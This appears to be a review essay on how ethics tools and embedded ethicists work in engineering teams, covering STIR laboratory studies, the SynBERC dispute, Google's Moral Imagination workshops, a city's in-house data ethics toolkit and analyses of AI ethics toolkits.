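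A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality asked her team to let users choose a skin colour, because the software showed everyone white hands. She cited research suggesting that diversity would bring users back, an argument based on evidence and customer retention that her company was supposed to respect. She also described how strange it had been to see white hands in place of her own. Her team told her that nobody had asked for the feature, and made the hands grey.

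Her story also appears in *It's about power*, and the body scanner appears in both Widder's 2024 study and the one with Nafus. The three studies share some interviewees, so they provide less independent support for one another than their combined 123 interviews would suggest.

### Whether the pattern has lasted

These interviews had all ended by late 2023. More recent publications support similar conclusions, though they add few new interviews. The review by Deng and colleagues, for example, reports widespread complaints about weak organisational support. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) revisits the older case of a technology worker called Francine, who identified an ethical problem and told her colleagues, but nothing really changed. It argues that researchers in human-computer interaction have concentrated too much on helping individual workers identify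 and address problems.

IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a 2024 survey of 421 developers by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so they must have connected their work with its effects on society. Some may have noticed in time but lacked the power to change anything. Others may have been more like the robot engineers in Denmark, who recognised the harm years later, when somebody asked.

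## Ethicists working inside laboratories and engineering teams

An ethicist who joins a laboratory or an engineering team can ask about possible harm while engineers are still building the product. The ethicist can also learn the team's vocabulary, go to its meetings and ask about decisions its members already face. That would remove most of what makes an ethics tool seem foreign, although the team might still find the ethicist's aims strange.

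### A sheet of paper with four boxes

Erik Fisher, who had argued for bringing ethics in at the point where engineers make decisions, spent 33 months with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. There he developed a decision protocol, a sheet of paper with four boxes. He then directed Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its humanists and social scientists took the sheet into other laboratories, ideally for 12 weeks each.

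Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist who worked on the project, explains the boxes in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015). The visitor and a researcher write down an "opportunity", meaning any situation that calls for a decision, along with the considerations that bear on it and the alternatives open to the researcher. The last box is for the outcome, which is the researcher's choice, and no box is labelled "ethics". They repeat the exercise as the research goes on.

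In Fisher's standard example, a doctoral student remarked that a material was "messy". The laboratory director's design specified that material and no other. Fisher and the student spent a few weeks discussing what was wrong with it and what else might work, and the student switched to one that was better for both the experiment and the environment. The switch opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

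This is a modulation in Fisher's sense. STIR researchers call a modulation de facto when the people doing the research overlook the social and ethical factors involved, reflexive when they notice them, and deliberate when they take them into account on purpose. In *STIR*, the project's annual report, Fisher and Guston (2011) describe how the sheet helps researchers list more alternatives and more considerations, including environmental or public concerns. Occasionally the new considerations and alternatives combine, and the researcher changes course.

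The change doesn't have to be ethical. Fisher and Guston give the example of a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He made a change that was seemingly just an improvement to the experiment, switching from testing the wet cycle to testing the dry cycle, which was much more revealing.

### Eight doctoral students in Delft and Tempe

Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, reported two STIR studies of doctoral students in molecular biology, one at Delft in the Netherlands and one at Arizona State University. At each site, Schuurbiers followed two students for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. Another four students, the "controls", gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

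Many of the conversations were about doing the research more efficiently. Schuurbiers asked one student, who kept preparing small amounts of a solution, whether a bigger batch would save time. Another student found a calculation error while going back over work he had been explaining. Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, because it doesn't involve examining the researcher's values and assumptions, as second-order learning does.

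The clearest change in behaviour was in safety. Some students wore two gloves to keep acrylamide off their skin, then opened a cupboard without taking the outer one off. When Schuurbiers mentioned this at a laboratory meeting, the group argued heatedly about safety rules, including the lab coat rule, which nobody seemed to follow. A few days later, several people were wearing lab coats. One of them had kept a clean, ironed coat on a chair and had been meaning to wear it, despite expecting some colleagues to find this odd. Schuurbiers's remarks and the sight of a colleague in a lab coat finally prompted this person to follow the rule.

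Schuurbiers also heard concerns that the students had kept to themselves. One student in Delft had to choose between a human gene and a mouse gene to insert into a microbe. He discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, but told Schuurbiers that he had chosen the mouse gene partly because he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a micro-organism. An observer who only listened to laboratory conversation, as Lee and colleagues did at first, would have missed his unease.

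It is hard to tell how much the visits changed. The controls could have shown whether students become more reflective without a visitor, but Schuurbiers does not report how the two groups' final interviews compared. Schuurbiers thinks the second-order discussions were valuable mainly for the reflection itself, not for any visible change in practice. Fisher was not satisfied with that. According to Stavrianakis, when Schuurbiers presented the gene example at a project workshop in 2010, Fisher asked whether it had stuck with anyone and why he should care. Eighteen months after the Tempe study, that laboratory's director told the project that some changes had lasted, but suggested that they did so only if they related to the student's own research motivations.

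### Results from thirty laboratories

Fisher's closing report to the NSF, available on the grants website Grantome, covers 30 studies in 13 countries. Researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies, deliberated more about values in 83%, and changed a procedure or the direction of the research in 66%. Visitors could choose whether to structure their conversations around the sheet. The published percentages imply that practice changed in 20 of the 22 studies that used it this way and in none of the other eight.

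If the studies were independent, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 130,000 tries. Many were done in pairs by the same visitor, so the true figure is less extreme. But the sheet isn't the only possible explanation for the changes. Visitors may have given up on it in unwelcoming laboratories, so a laboratory's welcome could explain both the use of the sheet and the changes. The sheet is also a running record of decisions, so visitors who fill it in regularly are more likely to notice when a decision changes. And the visitors reported the changes themselves, presumably hoping to find some.

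Researchers did not always appreciate the result. In one laboratory, a conversation with a visiting ethicist about waste led a researcher to stop putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and to call a meeting about whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question, and the researcher said the discussion might have been a "waste of time", though he and the ethicist later began writing an opinion piece defending such discussions.

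Stavrianakis's more basic objection is that the method helps scientists pursue the aims they already have. He filled in the sheet more than a hundred times at a laboratory in Basel. One researcher there, Giovanni, was developing a cheaper way to make an antibiotic for drug-resistant infections. Under "considerations", they noted that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics. Under "alternatives", Giovanni thought of also approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne too. He seemed to see no conflict in moving from a global health problem to skin care. Stavrianakis gave him a typed copy of the sheet, hoping it would make him think further. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

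Fisher wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down. That was a sensible way to get into laboratories, but it left visitors poorly prepared to deal with research that ought to slow down. Schuurbiers admits that visitors depend on their hosts' goodwill and have no authority over them when the two sides seriously disagree about values. Fisher also worried that the project might only be "doing the modern project better".

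### The breakdown at SynBERC

The Human Practices programme was part of the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley that wanted to turn biology into an engineering discipline. The anthropologists Rabinow and Bennett recall that the NSF would fund the centre only if it included an "ethics" component, which its future director, Jay Keasling, was willing to accept. Rabinow and Bennett did not want to be advisers, and in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* they argued that biologists, anthropologists and ethicists worked on shared problems, so collaboration required more than observation, advice or oversight.

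By the summer of 2011 Paul Rabinow had resigned. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a campaign site's reprint of a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan, gives both sides. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for disasters, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He feared that somebody could obtain harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble them into a deadly virus. He said he was fed up with the scientists' indifference to the society funding them. Three of his doctoral students also left their positions at the centre.

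Keasling replied that Rabinow had failed to explain what he wanted to do and then failed to do it. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, said Rabinow had never produced a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies had also asked for advice on what to tell the public after a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility. They also disagreed about the danger. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist ordering customised sequences from a company "kind of far-fetched" and said that synthetic biologists policed themselves.

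The NSF was the nearest thing to a neutral party. In March 2010 it criticised parts of the centre's security research as mainly observational and called for a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, replaced Rabinow as head of the programme. This counts somewhat against Rabinow's account. But the NSF declined to explain its reasons to the newspaper, and its criticism doesn't show that the biologists would have acted on better advice.

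Costa's complaint about the handbook is an example of the foreignness account, while Rabinow complained that he could make recommendations but could not get anyone to follow them. Both may be right. Costa thought that the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Rabinow had access. He had studied molecular biology on an NSF fellowship, he had an official role, and the centre paid him about $723,000 over five years. A clearer handbook would probably have helped, but it would not have settled what his job was, because the companies wanted help with public communication and he wanted the scientists to take a threat seriously.

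Palmer and Endy (2013), in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, describe the work as the centre's "Practices Thrust", which was meant to guide best practices and policies. The title no longer included the word "Human", and bioengineers were speaking for the programme. Stavrianakis was one of Rabinow's students and also resigned from SynBERC, so he criticised STIR as someone who had hoped for much deeper collaboration.

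### One or two days at Google

Lange and colleagues thought that embedding ethicists for long periods might be impractical in a company, so they held workshops instead. Between 2019 and 2025 they ran more than 70 for product and research teams at Google, with about 1,000 participants. They called the method Moral Imagination, by which they mean the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and then imagine other perspectives that reveal new options or considerations. They wanted engineers to see ethics as part of their job.

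Teams chose to take part, usually because a team lead, product manager or other member had asked for a workshop. The facilitators first talked to that person about the project, then wrote a "technomoral scenario", a story set in a future where the ethical problems of the team's technology have become obvious.

The workshop had three phases. In the Reflect phase, participants played users, regulators, affected communities or people trying to misuse the technology, and described the technology from that perspective. In the Articulate phase, they discussed which values and interests were at stake, what their responsibilities were and what they were unsure about. In the Action phase, they wrote "Responsibility Objectives", which committed the team to a particular investigation, design change or review. These were meant to go into the documents where the team already recorded its goals and product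 requirements.

Lange and colleagues explain why workshops succeed or fail in terms of epistemic trust, or how credible a workshop seems to its participants. In their model, a workshop's design affects trust, trust leads people to engage, and engagement leads to better ethical reasoning and to action afterwards. They divide epistemic trust into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What participants need to feel | One sign of it |
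|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethics has to do with their own project | They refer to the workshop in later technical discussions |
| Inclusivity | They can disagree safely, whatever their rank | Junior members say something substantial |
| Agency | They are doing the thinking themselves | They talk about "our responsibility", not management's |
| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | They accept challenges to their assumptions |
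| Alignment | Ethics supports the work they are trying to do | They take follow-up action |

The table also shows a weakness in the model. Follow-up action is used as a sign of trust, but it is also supposed to result from trust. Unless researchers measure trust separately from action, any team that acts on a workshop will count as having trusted it, and no finding could contradict the model.

### How the facilitators arrived at 24 failures

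Lange and colleagues closely studied an unreported number of workshops, choosing ones that were well documented and differed from one another, then checked the rest for the same patterns and for exceptions. The material included slides, scenarios, draft commitments, facilitators' notes and records of the discussions they held after each workshop. Lange also observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants.

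They picked out "critical incidents" from this material, meaning episodes in which a team took up an ethical question, got stuck, resisted, dismissed the exercise as irrelevant or passed the responsibility to somebody else. They sorted the incidents by the five dimensions, added categories for recurring patterns, and grouped similar incidents into 24 types of failure. Twenty of these types involve one dimension each, and the other four involve a conflict between two, such as when a facilitator's expertise wins respect but makes participants afraid to speak.

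Because the five dimensions were in the coding scheme from the start, the analysis was unlikely to show that engineers ignore ethics for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, teams approaching a major launch tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most, and Lange and colleagues classify this as a failure of alignment. But such a team may trust the facilitators completely and still have no time for them, so the incentives account explains the postponement at least as well.

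### What put engineers off

Several of the failures are closely related to the claim that ethics tools seem foreign. One is external imposition, where participants felt the workshop was being done to them. This happened even though attendance was voluntary, because one member could sign up a whole team. It was more common in groups of 20 or more than in groups of the recommended 8 to 16. Some participants asked whether the facilitators were imposing their own values or would block them for what they said.

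In a workshop for a team working on core computing infrastructure, an engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators were there to constrain the design. The facilitators later gathered that the resistance came from earlier corporate training, which had seemed abstract and remote from engineering. They paused to explain that the workshop was not punitive and that the scenario was meant to help the team examine its own choices. The guarded participants then joined in more readily.

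This is good anecdotal evidence that presentation matters, since the team and the exercises stayed the same. However, the engineer had asked about constraints and was told there would be none. The team may have relaxed because ethics now seemed closer to its work, or because it had learned that the workshop could not interfere with that work.

Discussions of fairness or autonomy also failed when they stayed abstract and never informed a design decision. Participants who remembered a corporate ethics course or a philosophy class often doubted that any philosophical approach could help them. This was mostly a problem in the early workshops, before the facilitators learned to tie each concept to an example from the project.

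Lange and colleagues use the term "idiom dominance" for the problem of one field's jargon taking over a discussion. When the jargon was technical, people compared engineering solutions and paid little attention to the ethics. When it was philosophical, with words like "deontology" and "virtue", the engineers felt alienated. The facilitators switched to plain language that they thought kept the meaning.

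Plain language did not help facilitators who misunderstood the technology. Lange and colleagues call this technical incredibility, and several times a single mistake changed the mood of a workshop. One facilitator proposed a solution based on machine-learning ideas that the field had abandoned years earlier. In another workshop, the lead facilitator got the architecture of a team's networked system wrong. Team members exchanged glances, and several withdrew from the discussion. The co-facilitator, who knew more about such systems, agreed with the team that the description was wrong and explained why the ethical point still held once it was corrected. The team rejoined the discussion and identified risks specific to the system. Other workshops did not recover from such mistakes.

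Conley, a political scientist and one of the STIR visitors, won trust by becoming so good at a standard method of copying DNA that geneticists regarded her work as exemplary. This made it easier to ask them about wider issues. But Lange and colleagues found that facilitators with strong technical backgrounds sometimes accepted the engineers' way of seeing a problem too readily. One facilitator described doing the job well as "earning the right to push back".

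### Commitments in project documents

Lange and colleagues call the last of these failures isolation from practice, meaning that a team could have an excellent discussion that had no effect on its later work. When a team put concrete Responsibility Objectives into its project documents, the facilitators later found signs of continued attention in project discussions. They typically found few such signs after workshops that ended in general discussion.

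This finding is plausible, and it fits Morley and colleagues' proposal to put ethical prompts inside project-management software. But the facilitators did not systematically follow up with every team, and they give no numbers. A team already committed to acting would also be more likely to write its commitments down, and a commitment in a project document is easier to trace than an engineer's private change of mind.

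One team's experience also shows that a document may not last. Soon after its workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the project, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. The team had also made a presentation for the rest of the company and an internal website, and these lasted longer. The presentation attracted interest from neighbouring teams, and people kept discussing the ethics of the product area on the website.

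Lange and colleagues turned all this into nine design principles:

- Tailor the content to the team's project.
- Present the workshop as a joint inquiry, not a correction.
- Use facilitators who know both ethics and the technology.
- Organise the discussion so that everybody can speak and disagree.
- Leave the reasoning and the responsibility with the participants.
- Challenge their assumptions without losing their trust.
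- Agree the goals openly beforehand.
- Put the results into documents the team already uses.
- Explain why the workshop includes role-play.

When a senior manager dominated a workshop by defending decisions the team had already made, the facilitators followed the fourth principle. They asked for written answers before the next discussion and invited junior members by name to speak. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged the manager's earlier points.

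### What volunteers can show

The workshops provide fairly strong evidence that these failures happen. The participating teams were more willing than most, yet some of their members found the ethics abstract, imposed or badly informed. Less willing teams might have the same objections more often, or different ones, but the workshops can't show which because they included no teams that declined to take part.

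The evidence that the principles work is much weaker. The people who judged the workshops had also designed or run them. All seven authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind during at least part of the research, and three hold stock in Google's parent company. They acknowledge that they may have judged their own work too kindly. They did not formally measure outcomes, compare workshops that followed a principle with workshops that ignored it, or check consistently whether teams kept their commitments. They rightly call the failures and principles "practitioner hypotheses".

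They are less cautious when they call epistemic trust necessary, though not sufficient, for responsible innovation. To test this claim, researchers would have to measure trust and look for teams that had little of it but changed their products anyway. Compulsory reviews, like those Ahlawat and colleagues described, may produce such teams, because a team has to go through them whether it trusts them or not.

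### Trust that suits the company

Lange and colleagues discuss co-optation. If engineers trust a workshop because it supports their objectives, the workshop may lend legitimacy to objectives that somebody ought to question. The facilitators and participants have the same employer. Turning an ethical worry into a Responsibility Objective makes action more likely, but may also reduce the worry to something that fits the existing plan. Lange and colleagues also accept that no workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values, which they think requires other forms of governance.

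They answer that several features of the workshops reduce the risk. Teams attend by choice, and participants reason for themselves instead of receiving verdicts. Facilitators challenge assumptions, make room for junior staff to dissent, and invite teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem and whether they should give up some of their aims.

Voluntary attendance addresses the complaint about imposition better than the worry about co-optation, because a team facing an uncomfortable question can stay away. Inviting teams to give up an aim addresses that worry better, provided that teams sometimes accept. In the five episodes that Lange and colleagues describe in detail, no team abandons a product or feature. The closest case is a product team that had been avoiding a conflict between fairness and the need to scale up its system. The facilitators dropped their agenda to discuss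 the conflict, and the team revised its Responsibility Objectives for the next development cycle.

Google ran these workshops in the same years that it fell out with Gebru and Mitchell over their research, so it was evidently willing to host some ethics work while resisting work that threatened its business. That doesn't prove the workshops were co-opted. A count of how often teams gave up something the company wanted after a workshop would be better evidence, but Lange and colleagues do not provide one.

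## A city that built its own ethics toolkit

If ethics tools fail mainly because they seem foreign, a tool that an organisation makes for its own engineers should do well. One large European city made such a tool, and *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when a willing team of AI developers used it. The paper does not name the city and uses pseudonyms for the team members.

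The city developed a manifesto for the responsible use of data with residents, businesses and public bodies. Its own ethics experts and designers then spent several years turning the manifesto into workshop materials for technical teams. By autumn 2023 the manifesto was five years old and teams had been using the materials for about a year. Sonja Rattay, who had worked as a designer, spent five weeks on site with two teams in the innovation department, and joined meetings online for three months in total before and after. She also helped to develop a route planner for people with mobility impairments. The study draws on 13 formal interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions.

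The 2025 paper concentrates on one team of five. The toolkit was hardly external to this team, because colleagues had written it and fitted it to the way technical teams worked, and its aims were official city policy. Its vocabulary still came from a manifesto, but in the workshops, each team had to connect the manifesto's values to its own project.

### Four steps on a poster

One of the city's ethics experts leads a team's first workshop. It opens with a general introduction, because some people arrive unaware that their work raises ethical issues at all. The team then gathers around a poster as big as a tablecloth and takes its own project through four steps:

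1. Specify what the project is about and whom it is for. Even people who have worked together for a long time are often surprised by the answers.
2. Answer questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project.
3. Rate the project on each value, and list the risks that come with the low scores.
4. Think of ways to reduce those risks, decide which matter most, and write a short brief. The team cuts the brief off the poster and hangs it up by its desks.

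Afterwards the team picks one member to keep the process going. The workshops at Google lasted a day or two, but the city expected its teams to run a smaller version themselves for every new project.

In the team of five, the job went to Nadine, a data scientist. The team had run one workshop without an expert before Rattay arrived, and Rattay attended three more. This counts as adoption, which most researchers studying ethics tools never get to observe.

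### From a sticky note to the backlog

The team planned its work in three-week periods called sprints. At the start of each sprint, members chose tasks from the backlog, a running list of outstanding work, and agreed who would do each task and what would count as finishing it. Nadine told Rattay that anything of reasonable size had to be on this list, "otherwise it will not be considered to be picked up". An idea left on a sticky note had no hours or person assigned to it, even if everyone in the workshop had liked it. Nadine also wanted the team to treat ethics as normal shared work, and the team took its normal work from the backlog.

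One such idea was to define a second persona for the route planner, an imaginary user for designers to keep in mind, with more complicated accessibility needs than the first. Nadine had to turn the idea into a ticket (an entry on the backlog), which meant choosing and wording a first step. On her own initiative, she added an instruction to collaborate with a designer, because the persona would shape the project quite a bit and she worried that somebody would forget to involve the people who ought to have a say in it. She also wondered whether finding out what this user needed should be a separate ticket, but leaned towards a single one because "otherwise things are just moving so slowly".

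Nadine's colleagues appreciated getting concrete tasks out of abstract discussions, but she had to make moral judgements for five people on top of her ordinary job. She said her title felt heavy and that the responsibility was "just too much on my shoulder". The researchers replaced her real title with "Ethics Owner" in the published quotation to protect the city's anonymity, so readers can't tell how much the wording of the real title contributed to that feeling.

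Getting a task onto the backlog did not guarantee that anyone would do it. In *You are doing it wrong*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier draft of the study, Rattay (2024) describes a task that kept coming up in the ethics workshops, which was to publish the team's code so that anyone could inspect it. It was among the most straightforward tasks on the list, but it often stayed there undone. Nadine believed that everyone should publish their code, but said that "you feel kind of naked" doing it, and that the team became nervous and perfectionist once it started. Neither foreignness nor incentives easily explains this, because publishing code is a familiar task for developers and Nadine blamed nerves rather than a manager or a deadline.

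### Moral stress

Much of what the team felt is what management researchers call moral stress. Reynolds, Owens and Rubenstein (2012), in *Moral Stress*, define it as a psychological state that arises when people are uncertain whether they can fulfil their moral obligations. They expected managers to feel it when different groups, or a manager's own roles, compete for limited resources. They also proposed that the effect depends on how attentive the manager is to the moral side of those claims, a kind of attention that ethics workshops try to increase.

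Nursing has an older and narrower term, moral distress, for knowing the right thing to do when the institution makes it nearly impossible. Fourie (2017), in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress?*, argues that the term should also cover the distress of not knowing what is right, provided that researchers distinguish the two. The city's developers experienced both kinds, which may need different remedies. An ethics consultation may help somebody who is uncertain, but somebody who already knows what is right needs the power to do it.

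Within the team, the trouble was mostly uncertainty about how well it was doing. In Rattay's first week, Paul, an AI specialist, said, "You can tell us what we are doing wrong!" Sarah, who led the team, was sure there was "so much we are not doing great at the moment", such as running workshops too late. But Rattay was impressed by how well they had made the toolkit part of their work. Nobody outside the team assessed its efforts or told it what would be good enough, so its members compared themselves with the ideals in the manifesto. They got on well, which helped. They reviewed one another's work, could point out that a task was unfinished, and had room to argue.

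Relations with the rest of the organisation were harder. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments became keen on AI, and senior management wanted a version for the city. In an ethics workshop, a meeting to refine the backlog and again in sprint planning, the developers asked whom it was for and why they were building it. At the backlog meeting Johan, the project manager, said that the steering group had its own ethical and probably legal people, "so that is not our responsibility". Sarah agreed but remained concerned.

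The city's lawyers could judge whether a project complied with regulations. But the team also had doubts about projects that might meet every regulation when, as one member put it, "your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". Such doubts ended up as a "political choice" for a manager to sign off, but some choices are for elected politicians, not civil servants, to make.

The hesitation of Rattay's team may have been a good sign, because the team had at least noticed where its mandate ended. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Values and Technological Change*, studied how municipalities deal with data ethics and concluded that civil servants who don't recognise a choice as ethical or political can make decisions that exceed their mandate.

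The team's most painful doubts concerned people outside the organisation. To help wheelchair users, its members had trained a computer vision model to measure the usable width of pavements narrowed by trees, signs, roadworks and badly parked vehicles. They later realised that the model could also detect misparked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. The city could use it to fine people more efficiently without making the pavements any easier to use, for example by penalising cyclists who had nowhere else to park. "We were so well meaning," Paul said, and he wondered whether they should have built the model. They put extra effort into making the potential for misuse known, but they still worried because they wanted to be open about their models and perhaps share them.

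Nadine realised that the route planner, by helping people get around obstacles, might relieve the pressure on other departments to design a more accessible city. She asked whether the team was "consolidating the situation instead of changing it". The developers had already added a note to their ideas board about sharing data on obstacles with officials, but they had no authority to rebuild pavements themselves.

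### What the organisation could not absorb

The toolkit fitted the team's work, so the team used it long enough to reach uncomfortable questions they had no authority to settle. Engineers in companies also see problems they lack the power to fix, but this case was milder than many of theirs. The employer was a public body that had invested for years in doing ethics well, and Rattay and colleagues say that nobody was wilfully ignoring the team.

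According to Rattay, the toolkit gave the team no channel for escalating a dilemma to higher management, and the departments that wanted AI had not gone through the same reflection. Timing made this worse, because projects usually reached the team after somebody else had identified a problem and imagined a solution. Even a workshop at the official start came after important decisions. The reflection also had no natural end, so the developers, whose tickets need a definition of "done", had to decide for themselves when they had thought enough about a dilemma.

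*Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2024), a short earlier version of the study, sorts the resulting burdens into three kinds. Changing a project takes extra time and money, and persuading the hierarchy to accept the change takes political effort. If the team can do neither, its members have to compromise their standards, which is an emotional burden.

In their 2025 paper, Rattay and colleagues recommend emotional support as well as time and resources. Organisations could hold debriefing sessions, let people admit that they feel inadequate, and reassure them that discomfort is part of the work. This would probably have helped Paul and Sarah, who took their doubts as evidence that they were failing. It would do much less for Nadine's worry about the route planner. A debriefing might make her feel better, but the pavements would be just as narrow, and an organisation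 could easily choose the debriefing because it is cheaper than fixing the problem. Rattay and colleagues also say that organisations have to change more broadly and that management must take responsibility for the emotional strain, but they are less specific about who should answer the questions that a team can't.

### How far one team's experience goes

A single case can refute the idea that an in-house tool is enough if it fits the work and goes to willing people, but it can't show how often such tools run into this trouble, or that the team kept using this one because it fit well. These developers were unusually receptive. Paul had long pushed for accessibility projects, and Sarah remembered conversations about ethical responsibility that predated the toolkit.

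The second team that Rattay visited belonged to the same department, and some of its members had attended the training, but only a few felt invested in ethics. Members said that they were "already ethical" because they always worked in a human-centred way, or that they did not handle sensitive data. The start-ups in Digital Catapult's programme had deflected questions about data in almost the same way, but their framework came from outside, whereas colleagues had made this team's toolkit.

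Rattay attributes the difference to relations within the teams. The second team was full of conflict and disagreed about who was responsible for what, so its members could not safely admit doubts to one another. This explanation is plausible, but the teams also differed in how much their members cared about ethics, and two teams are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

Rattay and colleagues argue more broadly that overlooked moral stress can explain why people rarely adopt ethics tools. Their main team does not fit this explanation well, because it felt the stress and kept using the toolkit. The second team gave up on ethical questions more readily, but its members called the questions unnecessary rather than distressing. Rattay and colleagues interpret this as self-protection, which may be right, but people who saw no problem would say the same thing.

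The researchers recognised signs of stress while analysing their notes and interviews, but nobody measured it before or after the toolkit arrived. Having a visiting ethics researcher there may also have prompted some of the self-criticism, particularly from people who had asked what they were doing wrong. The remark about gut feeling comes from the project manager in the 2025 paper but from the team lead in the 2024 one. This matters a little because the study is about who holds which responsibilities.

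*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) found signs of similar strain elsewhere. Several AI practitioners described what it calls ethical fatigue, which comes from staying committed in workplaces that undervalue ethical goals or only make a show of them. Women and members of racial minorities reported more of it when they had to represent inclusive perspectives in otherwise homogeneous teams. *Digital ethics by design* (Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, 2025) evaluated training that taught public-sector professionals to build values into digital technology. The training helped with accountability, but its success depended on the wider organisation.

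The toolkit's effect on the city's products is the least certain part of this case. Rattay and colleagues say the team used the toolkit to push for changes to its projects, but they don't report what became of the second persona or how many of Nadine's tickets the team completed. Someone with access to the backlog could count the tickets that came from ethics workshops and check whether they waited longer than the others.

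## What the tools' contents and records of their use show

A toolkit's text shows what its makers expected people to do with it, and a completed form shows what someone wrote when they had to respond. Unlike interviews, these documents don't depend on anyone's memory, though people filling in a form may still write what they think the reader wants.

### Toolkits written for engineers

For *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits. They searched in May and June 2021, partly by typing phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" into Google as a practitioner might, and found 57 candidates. They dropped 30, including seven that few people seemed to use, and aimed for variety among the rest. Technology companies made 16 of the 27. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits closely and copied out passages about values, users, the work involved and the organisation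 where it would be done. They then worked together to sort the passages into themes.

These toolkits already had most of the familiar features that proponents of the foreignness account recommend. Almost none explicitly discussed moral philosophy. Eleven included open-source code, and many fitted into software that machine-learning teams already used. One, Deon, was a command-line program that generated ethics checklists.

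The makers of the 27 toolkits mostly pictured the user as a developer or data scientist who could change the product. Deon's documentation says it is for "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done". The design firm IDEO wrote in its AI ethics cards that any team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature does not seem human-centred. But only Design Ethically offered resources for organising at work, which might give employees the power to insist on a pause. Many toolkits also urged users to consult the people a system might harm, without explaining how to find those people or what to do if they disagreed with the company.

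Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier research led them to look for gaps like these. Anyone can check whether a toolkit lacks certain advice, but it is harder to know whether that advice would have helped. For example, a page on office politics would probably have done little to help the engineer whose manager threatened to fire him over flood insurance.

The researchers kept only toolkits that showed some sign of use, such as a high search ranking or outside contributions to the code. Familiar toolkits may therefore be common in the sample because people prefer them, as the foreignness account would predict. Comparing the 27 toolkits in the sample with the seven that the researchers dropped for low use would be an easy but small test of this.

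A toolkit that is familiar to engineers can be foreign to other people. Wong and colleagues point out that designers, user researchers and members of the public may struggle to contribute when the toolkit is a piece of machine-learning software. A tool's makers may therefore have to choose which users it should be familiar to.

### A one-page tool for anyone who works with data

The Data Ethics Canvas, made by the British non-profit Open Data Institute, is a single page of questions about where data come from, whom a project affects, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The institute says anyone who works with data can use it at any stage. It recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024.

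Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025), in *Brokering Ethics*, interviewed 22 people who had used the Canvas. One of its main functions was to introduce people to the scope, practices and terminology of data ethics. Practitioners thus used it partly to learn the ethicists' language, whereas Hladikova and colleagues want tools in the practitioners' own language. Within projects, the Canvas mostly helped people assess the ethical demands and agree on them. It came with little guidance, so turning a discussion into results depended on individuals, who also had to overcome obstacles in their organisations.

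These interviewees were probably more enthusiastic than most practitioners. Seven worked for the Open Data Institute, and 12 described helping other organisations use the Canvas. Because companies are wary of discussing their decisions, Worth and colleagues did not ask for details of particular projects, so the interviews can't show whether the Canvas changed the outcome of any project.

### The same crash in two vocabularies

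Martinho's comparison of scholars and companies working on self-driving cars also appeared as a journal article, *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021). Martinho, Herber and colleagues reviewed 238 academic articles, more than half of which mentioned the trolley problem. They also collected 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test autonomous vehicles in California in June 2020. They looked for 21 ethical issues, taken from a review of AI ethics guidelines, by reading the reports and then searching them for keywords.

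The scholars and the companies both gave priority to safety and cybersecurity, and both accepted that autonomous vehicles would not eliminate accidents. But many scholars debated which moral theory a car should follow in an extreme traffic situation, while the companies wrote about traffic rules, collision avoidance and quick investigations after a crash. Martinho and colleagues interpret the companies' focus as a strategy for keeping legal liability low.

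Engineers would probably find it easier to follow an ethicist who wrote about collision avoidance instead of trolleys. But the two vocabularies raise different questions, because the trolley problem is about who gets hurt and liability is about who pays. A tool written entirely in the companies' terms could present an injured pedestrian mainly as a legal risk.

The reports are also an imperfect guide to how engineers think. Companies wrote them for investors, customers and regulators, in an overwhelmingly positive tone. Because the list of issues came from ethics guidelines, the researchers could have missed concerns that only engineers have a name for.

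### How researchers test the tools

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications about 27 tools and found no evidence that anyone had used seven of them. They started with 243 tools and picked a varied sample from the 145 that met their definition. Madaio also worked on *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

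Most of the publications described small, qualitative studies of usability. Nine used workshops, seven used worked examples, and three reported the developers' own experience with the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and two of those claimed to have studied only "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops.

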